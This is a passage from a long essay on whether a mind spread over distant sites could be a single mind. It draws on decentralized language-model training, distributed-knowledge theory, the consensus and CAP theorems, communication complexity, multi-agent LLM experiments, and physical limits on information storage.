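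Feeling unified is poor evidence that information is available throughout a mind, which weakens Sandberg's appeal to the brain. He notes that people still experience themselves as one after surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain. But in the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested such patients by showing a picture to only one half of the brain. When they showed a spoon to the right half, the patient said that he had seen nothing, because the left half, which controlled his speech, could not get at what the right half had seen. His left hand, which the right half controls, could still pick out a spoon by touch.

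### Training one model in several places

Engineers already build systems with fast local parts and slow global ones when they train a language model across several data centres. In ordinary training, many groups of machines each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes its own share of the text and calculates how to adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. The groups then average their adjustments to keep the copies identical, which requires moving a lot of data at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

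Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, had the groups synchronise rarely instead. Each of k groups starts from the same weights θ and trains alone for, say, 500 steps, by which time its weights have drifted to some new value θᵢ. The groups then average how far they have moved:

Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ)

A second optimiser uses Δ to update the shared weights, and each group replaces its own copy with the result before the next round. The copies diverge during each round, as Cannell's cultures do, but each merger removes the differences.

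In the main experiment, eight groups trained a small model of 150 million weights while communicating 500 times less than usual. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computing power. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

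*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) later found that training with eight groups that merged every 30 steps gave an error 3.9% higher than ordinary training for a model of 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two groups, the larger model did very slightly better than with ordinary training. Based on such results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight has about the same effect as dividing the available computing power by 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing power as a single site to train an equally good model.

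Engineers have used the method over real distances. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, trained a model across three countries on two continents and kept the machines busy 90–95% of the time. Jaghouar's company, Prime Intellect, later trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines that worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. A message to Mars and its reply can take 24 minutes, so latency alone would not have prevented one of those machines from being on Mars. Bandwidth would have been a bigger obstacle, because sending 10 billion adjustments of 8 bits each over a radio link of 5 megabits a second takes more than four hours.

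By 2026 Google had removed the need for the groups to wait for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) use a central program to merge the weights of whichever groups have reported in. A group that breaks down rejoins later with out-of-date weights and catches up. The drawback is that the groups no longer hold the same weights at the same time. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could shrink to work around failures and 27% for one that could not. Douillard (2026) reports in Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, that the method trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation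 would have. Gemma 4 models trained with the method averaged 64.1% accuracy in tests, against 64.4% with conventional training.

Some attempts fall further short. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), a small model trained across three supercomputers reached a perplexity of 34.7, while the same model trained in one place reached 28.2. Communication took only 6% of the time. The paper concludes that, for now, training across sites is a way to use scattered computing time, not to get a better model.

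Dedicated cables let sites stay in step without drifting. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a network of 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. A signal would cross it in 24 milliseconds, and each training step would take about 5 seconds. In Sandberg's terms, S would be about 0.005, the same as for a chip in 1999. Synchronising would add at most 5 days to a 100-day training run, but the links would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get enough power for one, because long links add points of failure and require more permits.

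All of these systems keep a complete copy of the model in each place. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) divided a single model into seven stages and gave each participant only one. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly home computers, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights over the internet, and machines joined or left more than 1,200 times. *Agora* compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold and achieved 63% of the efficiency of a data centre. The model is distributed in the strict sense, since no participant has enough of it to run it alone.

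Training can be spread over long distances because it tolerates delay. Suppose a group in Ohio reads a report that a road in Lagos has flooded. A copy in Oregon isn't affected by the report until the next merger, but the delay does no harm because nobody is using the copy during training. A running model tolerates less delay, because it produces its tokens one after another and each one has to pass through every layer. If the layers were split into seven stages in seven cities, with 50 milliseconds between them, each token would take at least 0.35 seconds. If one of the stages were on Mars, each token would take at least 24 minutes, and an answer of 100 tokens would take 40 hours.

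### What would make it one mind

Whether a slow, scattered system is one mind depends on what a mind has to be. One account concerns experience. Takahashi draws on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed to explain why a person has a single experience instead of a collection of separate ones. In Takahashi's summary, the parts of a conscious system must be coupled, and mutual information measures the coupling:

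I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Mutual information is the number of bits that the state of one part reveals about the state of another. Two independent barometers on Earth and Mars have a mutual information of zero. If the Earth station stores a copy of a 10-bit reading from Mars, the two stations share 10 bits. But the full theory also requires the parts to affect one another, so matching records aren't enough. In Dennett's story, the brain and its computer duplicate matched perfectly for weeks without any link between them.

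Tononi's integrated information theory counts against a mind made of fast parts under slow ones, because it holds that where conscious systems would overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. The machines at the Mars station affect one another millions of times while a single message travels to Earth, so the theory probably implies two local minds, or a great many, and none that spans the planets. A commenter on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* gives a different reason for a similar view. If consciousness is a serial process, a mind could be divided between Earth and Jupiter's moons, but a single consciousness probably couldn't. Integrated information theory is heavily disputed, and a functionalist could reply that a slow experience is still an experience.

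Since access doesn't require experience, as with Block's radio network, a company or a court is a more useful comparison here than a conscious brain. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. A simple vote can fail to deliver that. Suppose that the Earth–Mars mind gains a third station on the Moon, and that it should launch a repair craft only if the new mast is strong enough and the weather will be clear:

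| Station | Is the mast strong enough? | Will the weather be clear? | Launch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moon | Yes | No | No |
| Mars | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each station is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for a launch and a majority rejects the launch. The group can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the conditions and deriving the decision from the results. It then launches the craft although two of its three stations would not have done so. List and Pettit take this kind of case to show that a group can have a view that differs from the views of most of its members.

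Their definition sets no time limit. Votes from Mars may take 12 minutes to arrive, and votes from across a galaxy 100,000 years, but the system can still be one agent as long as its decisions are consistent with one another. List has since argued, using integrated information theory, that such groups probably aren't conscious. Being one agent also doesn't give every part the same information. The three stations can decide on a launch by exchanging only yes-or-no votes, and the Earth station still won't know what the Mars station saw that made it doubt the mast.

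## Whether the whole knows what its parts know

Premise 3 is that a mind has access to whatever any of its parts has access to. People often talk about organisations this way. They may say a company knew about a faulty brake because one engineer had a test report in a drawer, even though the manager who approved the car never saw it. There can be good reasons to hold the company responsible, but the report didn't help the manager decide.

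*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gave computer scientists a precise way to describe such cases. Suppose the Earth station has a manufacturer's letter warning that every mast in batch 7 has a cracked weld, and the Mars station has a delivery note showing that its new mast came from batch 7. Anyone who had read both documents would know that the mast on Mars has a cracked weld. Neither station knows this, so the Mars station puts the mast up.

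| State of knowledge | Definition | How the stations could reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distributed knowledge | Someone who knew everything that the members know would know the fact | They have it already, with one document each |
| Individual knowledge | A particular member knows the fact | Earth sends the letter to Mars |
| Everyone knows | Every member knows the fact | Mars reports the crack back to Earth |
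| Common knowledge | Everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end | No exchange of messages that might go astray can produce it |

Formally, a station knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with the station's information. The delivery note doesn't settle whether the masts in batch 7 are sound, and the letter doesn't settle which batch Mars received. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with all the members' information combined. The note and the letter together are consistent only with a cracked mast on Mars, so the stations have distributed knowledge of the crack. Neither station knows about it alone, even though this definition counts a station as knowing everything that follows from its information, whether or not it has done the reasoning.

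If "the whole has access" means only that the group has distributed knowledge, premise 3 is true by definition. But access requires being able to use the information within a stated time, and no part of the mind can do anything about the crack until one of the documents travels. The premise is much closer to true for a program on a single computer. When several processors get all their knowledge from one shared memory, the four states in the table are equivalent, as Halpern and Moses point out. The states differ when each processor has its own memory and a network connects the processors.

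### Why the generals never attack

Whether a fact is common knowledge can determine what a group can do. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both answer no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have known at once that the mud was on his. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both answer yes.

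Without the announcement, they could never have worked this out, because Alice would not have known that Bob knew anyone was muddy. The children had to hear the father together; telling each of them privately would not have helped.

The parts of a distributed mind have to rely on messages because they can't gather in one place to hear an announcement. The coordinated attack problem shows how hard that is. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of a valley, with the enemy between them. They will win if they attack together, but either would lose alone, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured.

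General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so A won't attack yet. General B realises this and sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B does not know it arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, which leaves A with the same doubt. This continues without end, so the generals never attack even though every message arrives.

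A short proof shows that no procedure can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose one does, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which an attack can happen. This number is not zero, because the generals have no plan to attack unless they hear from each other, so call it k + 1. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack together or not at all, the other general must attack even if it did not arrive. Then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts k + 1 being the smallest number.

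Each delivered message adds at most one level to what the generals know about each other's knowledge, but common knowledge has infinitely many levels. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that where messages may fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. The time on a shared clock, for example, needs no messages. At five o'clock it becomes common knowledge among all who can see the clock that it is five o'clock.

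Even reliable messages can't produce common knowledge if they can take any length of time to arrive, or if their delivery time is even slightly uncertain. Suppose a message from Earth always reaches Mars either exactly 12 minutes after Earth sends it or one second later, and carries no time stamp. After 12 minutes and 1 second, Earth can be sure that Mars has the message. Mars can't tell whether the message came promptly or late, so it has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that Earth is sure. Earth has to allow for that wait, so it can't be sure that Mars is sure until 12 minutes and 2 seconds have passed. Each further level of certainty about the other's certainty takes another second, so Earth and Mars never reach common knowledge.

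With a time stamp and perfectly synchronised clocks, the stations would have common knowledge after 12 minutes and 1 second. Real clocks are never perfectly synchronised, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no practical system can gain new common knowledge. The same is true of people, because the children may take in their father's words at slightly different moments.

People and computers coordinate anyway, because they rarely need full common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define weaker states that real systems can reach. For example, everyone may come to know a fact within a few seconds of one another, or by the time their own clocks show noon. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a revised definition of common knowledge, so that the older analyses still work in changing situations where the traditional kind does not arise. The generals could also accept a small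 risk. If each messenger has a 90% chance of getting through, independently of the others, General A can send ten and attack at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. The chance that A attacks alone is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

The impossibility of common knowledge therefore matters less for access than it might seem. The Mars station can act on the warning about the mast once it receives the letter, whether or not it knows that Earth knows the letter arrived. The parts need common knowledge only when they must act at the same moment with no risk of one acting alone.

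### When a part stops answering

A mind that acts as a whole has to settle on one decision, even if some of its parts may have broken down. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that this is sometimes impossible to guarantee. Their theorem is about processes, or running programs, that exchange messages and have to agree on a yes or a no. It rests on these assumptions:

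- Every message arrives eventually, but there is no limit on how long it can take or on how slowly a process can run.
- The processes have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use timeouts, and they can't tell a dead process from a slow one.
- Each process is deterministic, so its state and the message it receives fix what it does next.
- One process may stop without warning.

Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee that the processes ever reach a decision. The theorem applies to every procedure that can produce either answer, depending on the processes' starting states, and never lets two processes decide differently.

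Fischer and colleagues call a state of the system undecided if both answers are still possible, and first show that some starting position is undecided. If none were, there would be two starting positions that differed only in one process's initial vote, yet one would always lead to yes and the other to no. If that process stopped at once, the others could not tell the two positions apart and would reach the same answer in both, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided state, for any waiting message, some order of events delivers the message and leaves the system undecided. Therefore, even if every message is eventually delivered, an unlucky series of delays can keep the system undecided for ever.

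The theorem still leaves a good deal possible, because real systems need not meet all its conditions. For example, they have clocks. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* explains that servers can reach agreement if messages eventually start to arrive within a predictable time, keep doing so for long enough, and fewer than half of the servers crash. Most practical systems choose a leader and replace it when it hasn't responded for too long. They may replace a leader that is only slow, but in a well-designed system this wastes time without producing two conflicting decisions.

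Another way out is to let the processes toss coins when they are stuck. Eventually enough of the coins will match, so the processes will reach a decision with probability 1, although there is no time by which they are certain to have decided. Waiting can also be enough if the silent process recovers.

These remedies either slow a scattered mind down or leave it with less information. They work only if fewer than half the stations crash, so a mind with stations only on Earth and Mars could not tolerate a single crash. With a third station on the Moon, it could tolerate one. The Earth and Moon stations, little more than a second apart by radio, could then agree on most things within seconds by forming a majority without Mars. But they would be deciding without the latest news from Mars, which the whole mind has according to premise 3.

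Lost connections cause trouble even if every part is working. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer suggested that a web service can't guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch published a proof in 2002, and the result is known as the CAP theorem. A service is consistent if it always gives the answers that a single central server would have given. It is available if every request eventually gets an answer. A partition is a break in the network that leaves some servers unable to reach others. According to the theorem, if the network can lose messages, no service that lets people read and change a shared record can guarantee both consistency and availability.

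The Earth–Mars mind would face this choice regularly, because the sun comes between the two planets about every two years and disrupts radio contact for around two weeks. Suppose that during one of these breaks the Mars station changes the shared entry for its wind turbine to either "damaged" or "repaired". Somebody then asks the Earth station about the turbine. Earth has received the same signals in both cases, so any answer it gives would be wrong in at least one of them. It can either risk a wrong answer or give none until contact resumes.

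Gilbert and Lynch add that a very slow message has the same effect as a lost one. They also exempt services that need no coordination, such as one that returns π to 100 decimal places. Similarly, a record that never changes, such as Earth's copy of last year's weather on Mars, is as accurate during the break as before it. The theorem therefore restricts access to current information much more than access to an archive.

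Engineers knew of the trade-off in the 1970s, according to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015). The paper explains that a system that makes many copies look like one may have to delay operations until a lost connection returns. Designers can choose differently for different parts of a system. A web cache answers quickly with a page that may be out of date. Chubby, a small store of shared settings that many of Google's other systems rely on, keeps its answers consistent, but network failures can make it unavailable.

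These two theorems underlie the limit Takahashi sees for an agent with copies in distant places, though he accepts that the agent could usually get round them by waiting until a failure is repaired. Neither theorem limits how much information the mind can hold or how much its parts can eventually send one another, so a mind with no deadlines could largely ignore them.

### What it costs to establish a joint fact

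Besides waiting, the parts have to send each other data. Communication complexity, a field the computer scientist Andrew Yao founded in 1979, studies how many bits two parties must exchange to answer a question about data split between them. It doesn't count the computation each party does alone, so its lower limits apply however intelligent the parties are.

Take two stations that each hold an archive of n bits and want to check that the archives are identical. A method that is never wrong needs about n bits in the worst case, as many as sending the whole archive. If the stations accept a small chance of error, they can do far better:

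1. Earth treats its archive as one enormous whole number, x, and picks a prime number p at random from the first 100n primes.
2. It sends p to Mars, together with the remainder when x is divided by p.
3. Mars divides its own number, y, by p and compares the remainders.

If the archives are the same, the remainders always match. If they differ, the remainders match only when p divides the difference between x and y. That difference is less than 2ⁿ, so it has fewer than n different prime factors, and the chance of picking one of them is below n/(100n), or 1%.

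With 8-bit archives, Earth's number might be 214 and Mars's 198. If Earth picks the prime 7, dividing by it leaves remainders of 4 and 2, which shows that the archives differ. The two numbers differ by 16, whose only prime factor is 2, so 2 is the only prime that would have given equal remainders.

The length of the message grows only as fast as log n. For archives of a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, the prime and the remainder take at most 52 bits each. Repeating the test ten times with new primes takes 1,040 bits and cuts the chance of missing a difference to less than one in 10²⁰. Those bits take a fifth of a millisecond to send over a radio link of 5 megabits a second, whereas the full archive would take more than two days.

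Another question about the same archives can require far more communication. Each archive might record, for each of n moments, whether its station picked up a burst of radio noise, and the question might be whether both stations ever picked one up at the same moment. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that answering this requires sending a number of bits proportional to n, even if the method can use random choices and has a small chance of error. Roughly speaking, this is because the answer may depend on a single moment out of a trillion, and any summary short enough to save much transmission is likely to leave that moment out.

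The worst case requires communication in proportion to the size of the records, but real records often need less. If Earth picked up only 20 bursts, it could send their times at 40 bits each, and Mars could check them after receiving 800 bits. But a mind that relied on premise 3 would need every joint fact to take little communication, and some take as much as moving the data. Once both records are complete, the mind has distributed knowledge of whether the two bursts ever coincided, but it may take days of transmission before any part can use the answer.

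### Groups of language-model agents

These theorems concern the best procedures anyone could design. Researchers have also tested how well existing AI systems pool what they know, using a method from social psychology. In a "hidden profile", which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, the facts that every member of a group has point to a wrong choice, while facts scattered among the members point to the right one. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on managing such discussions between AI agents, describes a 2012 meta-analysis of how groups of people do at this. They spent much more time on information they all had than on information only one member had, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

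Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks of this kind for groups of language models. In one, four agents must choose one of three refuges. They all know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill, which can still be reached by the driveway.

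Across 15 models, single agents that had all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts, but could discuss them, were correct 30.1% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% in groups and 98.1% when it had all the facts. Models that reasoned better alone were not reliably better in groups. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

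These figures don't predict how an ordinary team of agents would do. The tasks include shared facts chosen to mislead, the agents were not told that others had different information, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. GPT-4.1 also wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents nearly always failed before any discussion. The variations on the experiment are more informative because they show where the failure occurs.

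When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew, accuracy on three tasks rose only to 46.7%. In a separate test with 18 tasks, the researchers automatically included all of each agent's facts in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1, and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could combine the evidence once they saw it, but they had failed to share it, often because they agreed on an answer too early.

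Groups also did much better with a simple routine. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then every agent summed up the evidence and voted. With this routine, three models scored between 73% and 80% on the 18 tasks. Longer discussion alone did not have this effect. GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20.

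Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. This trend is suggestive at best, because there were only five tasks for groups of seven, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

Full disclosure worked so well partly because each agent had only a few facts, which fitted easily into one message. Agents that each held a trillion bits would run into the limits described in the previous section and would have to choose what to share.

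Other experiments test whether it helps to divide up work when the agents could all find the same information. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They gave the groups and the single agents the same prompts, tools and overall limit on reasoning steps. The results depended heavily on the task:

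| Task | Single agent's score | Change with the best kind of group | Change with the worst kind of group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

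The percentages for groups are relative to the single agent's score, so the best groups at financial analysis scored 63.1%. The average change across all tasks and kinds of group was −0.3%. In the financial tasks, one agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft planning, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could build a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

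Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the way groups share information. A single agent keeps everything it has seen and done in one memory, while the members of a group have to compress their experience into messages, which discards details and takes effort that could have gone into the task. Groups used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens to match a single agent's performance. They usually did worse than a single agent on tasks that it already got right more than about 45% of the time. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it accounts for less than half of the variation in results.

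None of these groups had more than four members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked at larger teams that build web applications, and found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. Above that size, coordination took up a growing share of each agent's effort. Token use doesn't measure quality, so this does not show that larger teams produced worse applications.

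### Finding the right item

A defender of premise 3 might reply that a mind doesn't need to pool all its information. Nobody has all their memories in mind at once, and people have access to a memory if they can recall it when they need it. A scattered mind could likewise leave its information where it is and fetch the right item on demand.

Communication complexity partly supports this. If the part of the mind on Mars stores a trillion bits and the part on Earth will need just one of them, but the Mars part has no information about which, then a single message from Mars has to contain a large share of the record to give Earth a good chance of having the right bit. If Earth can send a request first, it can specify the position in 40 bits, and Mars can reply with one. This requires an extra crossing, so the answer takes 24 minutes instead of 12.

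That only works if Earth knows where to look. A mind with a thousand sites and a billion items at each could keep a directory that gave every item a 128-bit label and a 10-bit site number. The directory would take up about 17 terabytes, which is manageable, but it would grow with the number of items. Each site would need its own copy to consult it without delay, and every copy would have to be updated whenever an item was added. During a break in communication, the CAP theorem would apply to the directory as it does to any other shared record.

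A mind can avoid a central directory by using a formula that assigns each item to a site based on the item's name. In Chord, a system that Ion Stoica and colleagues described in 2001, each of m sites keeps the addresses of only about log₂ m others, and a request passes from site to site until it reaches the one assigned that item. With a million sites, each keeps about 20 addresses, and a request takes about 10 steps on average. Ten steps would take one second at a tenth of a second each, or two hours at 12 minutes each.

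These methods find an item whose name or position the searcher already has. They would not have saved the Mars station from its cracked mast. The station could easily have found the manufacturer's letter by asking for warnings about batch 7, but nothing in its own records suggested that such a warning existed. The language models in the hidden-profile tests had the same difficulty. Li and colleagues noticed that the more successful models remarked when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew. *Consilience* treats this as a control problem, in which the system has to keep deciding whether to seek missing evidence, challenge a conclusion or end the discussion.

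The Mars station could instead ask every site a broad question, such as whether it has any information relevant to putting up a new mast. Each site would search its own store, so the archives wouldn't have to be sent. A warning from a nearby site might come back within seconds. But to be sure there was no warning anywhere, the station would have to wait for the most distant site to answer, because that site might have the letter.

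Questions sent to every site also take more work to answer as a mind grows. If each of a million sites sends one question a second to all the others, every site must handle about a million questions a second. Doubling the number of sites doubles the load on each and quadruples the total work. A mind that kept growing would eventually have to limit how often each site could send questions, or send each question to only a few sites and risk missing the one that had the answer.

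## How much information physics allows

Although adding sites makes a mind harder to search, it lets the mind store more. Premise 4 puts no limit on that storage, but physics limits how much information any single store can hold, send and erase. Scharf and Witkowski (2023) list the main limits in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* and suggest that these limits apply to all computation, in living things as well as machines.

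### One kilogram in one litre

In 2000 Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out the most that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do. He called it the "ultimate laptop". Its speed depends on its energy, because a computer processes information by moving from one distinguishable state to another, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for each move. With average energy E, a computer can perform at most

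2E/(πħ)

operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The energy of a kilogram of matter is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the laptop can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Spreading a mind over more places doesn't change this total if its supply of energy is fixed. If a designer divides the energy equally among N processors, each one runs at 1/N of the speed.

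Memory depends on how many distinguishable states the energy and volume allow. Lloyd estimated this by imagining that all the laptop's matter had turned into light inside a one-litre box. The light could hold about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits at nearly 600 million degrees, a state Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the sun.

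Storing one bit per atom would require less extreme conditions. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains roughly 10²⁵ atoms, so it would hold about a millionth as much information as the ultimate laptop. The Mars barometer would still need about 30 million billion years to fill it.

Lloyd's figure is an estimate for one way of using the matter. Jacob Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, defends a more general ceiling that he proposed in 1981. In bits, the Bekenstein bound is

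I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

where E is the total energy of the system, including the energy of its mass, and R is the radius of a sphere that encloses it. Sandberg rewrites this as 2.58 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram and metre of radius. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so with a kilogram inside it could hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. This is about 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate, so the bound is very generous. For a single proton it allows 44 bits.

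A finite space with finite energy has a finite number of distinguishable states, so it can hold only a finite amount of information. If someone could measure a particle's position along a ruler to unlimited decimal places, the digits could encode a whole library. Quantum mechanics prevents this because telling apart positions that are very close together takes a lot of energy.

Bekenstein's bound covers only complete, isolated systems whose own gravity is weak, and he warns that it may fail for large pieces of the universe. Critics have proposed counterexamples. The physicist Don Page imagined a sphere divided into many thin shells by perfectly conducting walls, with a single photon in one of the shells. Adding shells increases the number of places where the photon might be, and so the information, while the photon's energy stays about the same. Bekenstein replied that the walls have mass,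 and that the system obeys the bound by a wide margin when their energy is included. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) explains that such disputes depend on how one defines the energy and radius of a complete system.

These limits also depend on what counts as information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, analysed messages from a sender with access to all of space to an accelerating receiver who can detect signals in only part of it. The Bekenstein bound held for ordinary bits and quantum bits, but not for "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource useful for checking whether a message matches a guess. When they restricted the sender's space and energy as well, the bound also held for zero-bits. A mind that writes and reads its memory within one region is under both restrictions.

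### Larger stores and slower minds

A mind could try to hold more by packing more matter into the same space, but gravity eventually stops it. A mass M becomes a black hole if it shrinks within a radius of

2GM/c²

where G is the gravitational constant. For one kilogram this radius is 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. Lloyd calculates that the resulting black hole would hold only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, far less than the same kilogram could hold in a litre. *Black holes and information theory* adds that a store that has collapsed into a black hole is of no use to anyone outside it.

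A ball of any material kept at constant density also becomes a black hole if it grows large enough, because the radius at which it would collapse is proportional to its mass, which grows with the cube of its actual radius. At the density of water, this happens at a radius of about 400 million kilometres, well beyond the orbit of Mars. Solid structures fail at much smaller sizes. Sandberg estimates that a ball of diamond would crush itself if its radius exceeded about 9,760 kilometres, one and a half times the Earth's.

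No better material would remove the limit. *The holographic principle* sets out an argument by the physicist Leonard Susskind, which starts from the fact that a black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area. (Entropy measures how many states a system could be in, and so how much information it could hold.) Suppose that a ball had more entropy than a black hole of the same size. The ball must have less mass than that black hole, or it would have collapsed already. Someone could therefore drop a shell of extra matter onto it and turn it into exactly that black hole. But the total entropy would then have fallen, which the second law of thermodynamics, as physicists extend it to black holes, forbids. So the ball can hold at most

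I ≤ πc³R²/(ħG ln 2)

The holographic bound limits a sphere with a radius of one metre to 1.7 × 10⁷⁰ bits of information. A store at the limit would need twice the radius to hold four times as much, and signals would take twice as long to cross it.

A store made of ordinary matter has to expand faster than that. If it holds a fixed number of bits per kilogram, doubling its memory doubles its mass, and so doubles the radius below which it would collapse. Either way, a mind that keeps adding memory has to grow larger, which lengthens its internal delays.

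### Sending and erasing

Information also has to travel between the parts. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that a noisy channel can carry data almost without error up to a certain rate, and no faster:

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits a second, W is the width of the channel's frequency range in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. A radio link from Mars that uses a million hertz, with a signal 31 times as strong as the noise, has a capacity of 1,000,000 × log₂ 32, or 5 megabits a second.

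Each additional unit of power adds less capacity. Doubling the capacity of this link without using more frequencies would require a signal 1,023 times as strong as the noise, which takes 33 times the power. Distance also reduces capacity, because a radio signal spreads out as it travels. At ten times the distance, the same transmitter would deliver a hundredth of the power, and the capacity would fall to about 0.39 megabits a second. The mind could compensate with larger antennas or more channels, but both require matter and energy.

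Erasing has a cost of its own. According to a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer established in 1961, erasing one bit releases heat of at least

k_B T ln 2

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The reason is that the laws of physics don't let information simply vanish. When a computer resets a bit to zero, whatever distinguished the old 0 from the old 1 has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of the surroundings. Sandberg gives the cost as 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and about a hundredth of that at 3 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of deep space. At that temperature, the whole output of the sun would pay for about 1.4 × 10⁴⁹ erasures a second.

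In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which erase nothing and so need not use up energy. But a mind that keeps observing must eventually erase information, because once its memory is full, each new reading has to replace an old one, and errors also need clearing. Sandberg points out that a reversible mind can't count on undoing what it has learned from the outside world, because that world changes unpredictably. Landauer's principle therefore limits how much new information a full memory can take in with a given supply of energy.

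### Data that nobody keeps

Long before a mind reached any of these limits, its sensors would probably produce more data than it could send or store. Physicists already have this problem at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second. A full record of one crossing in ATLAS, one of the collider's main detectors, takes roughly a megabyte, so recording every crossing would produce about 40 terabytes a second.

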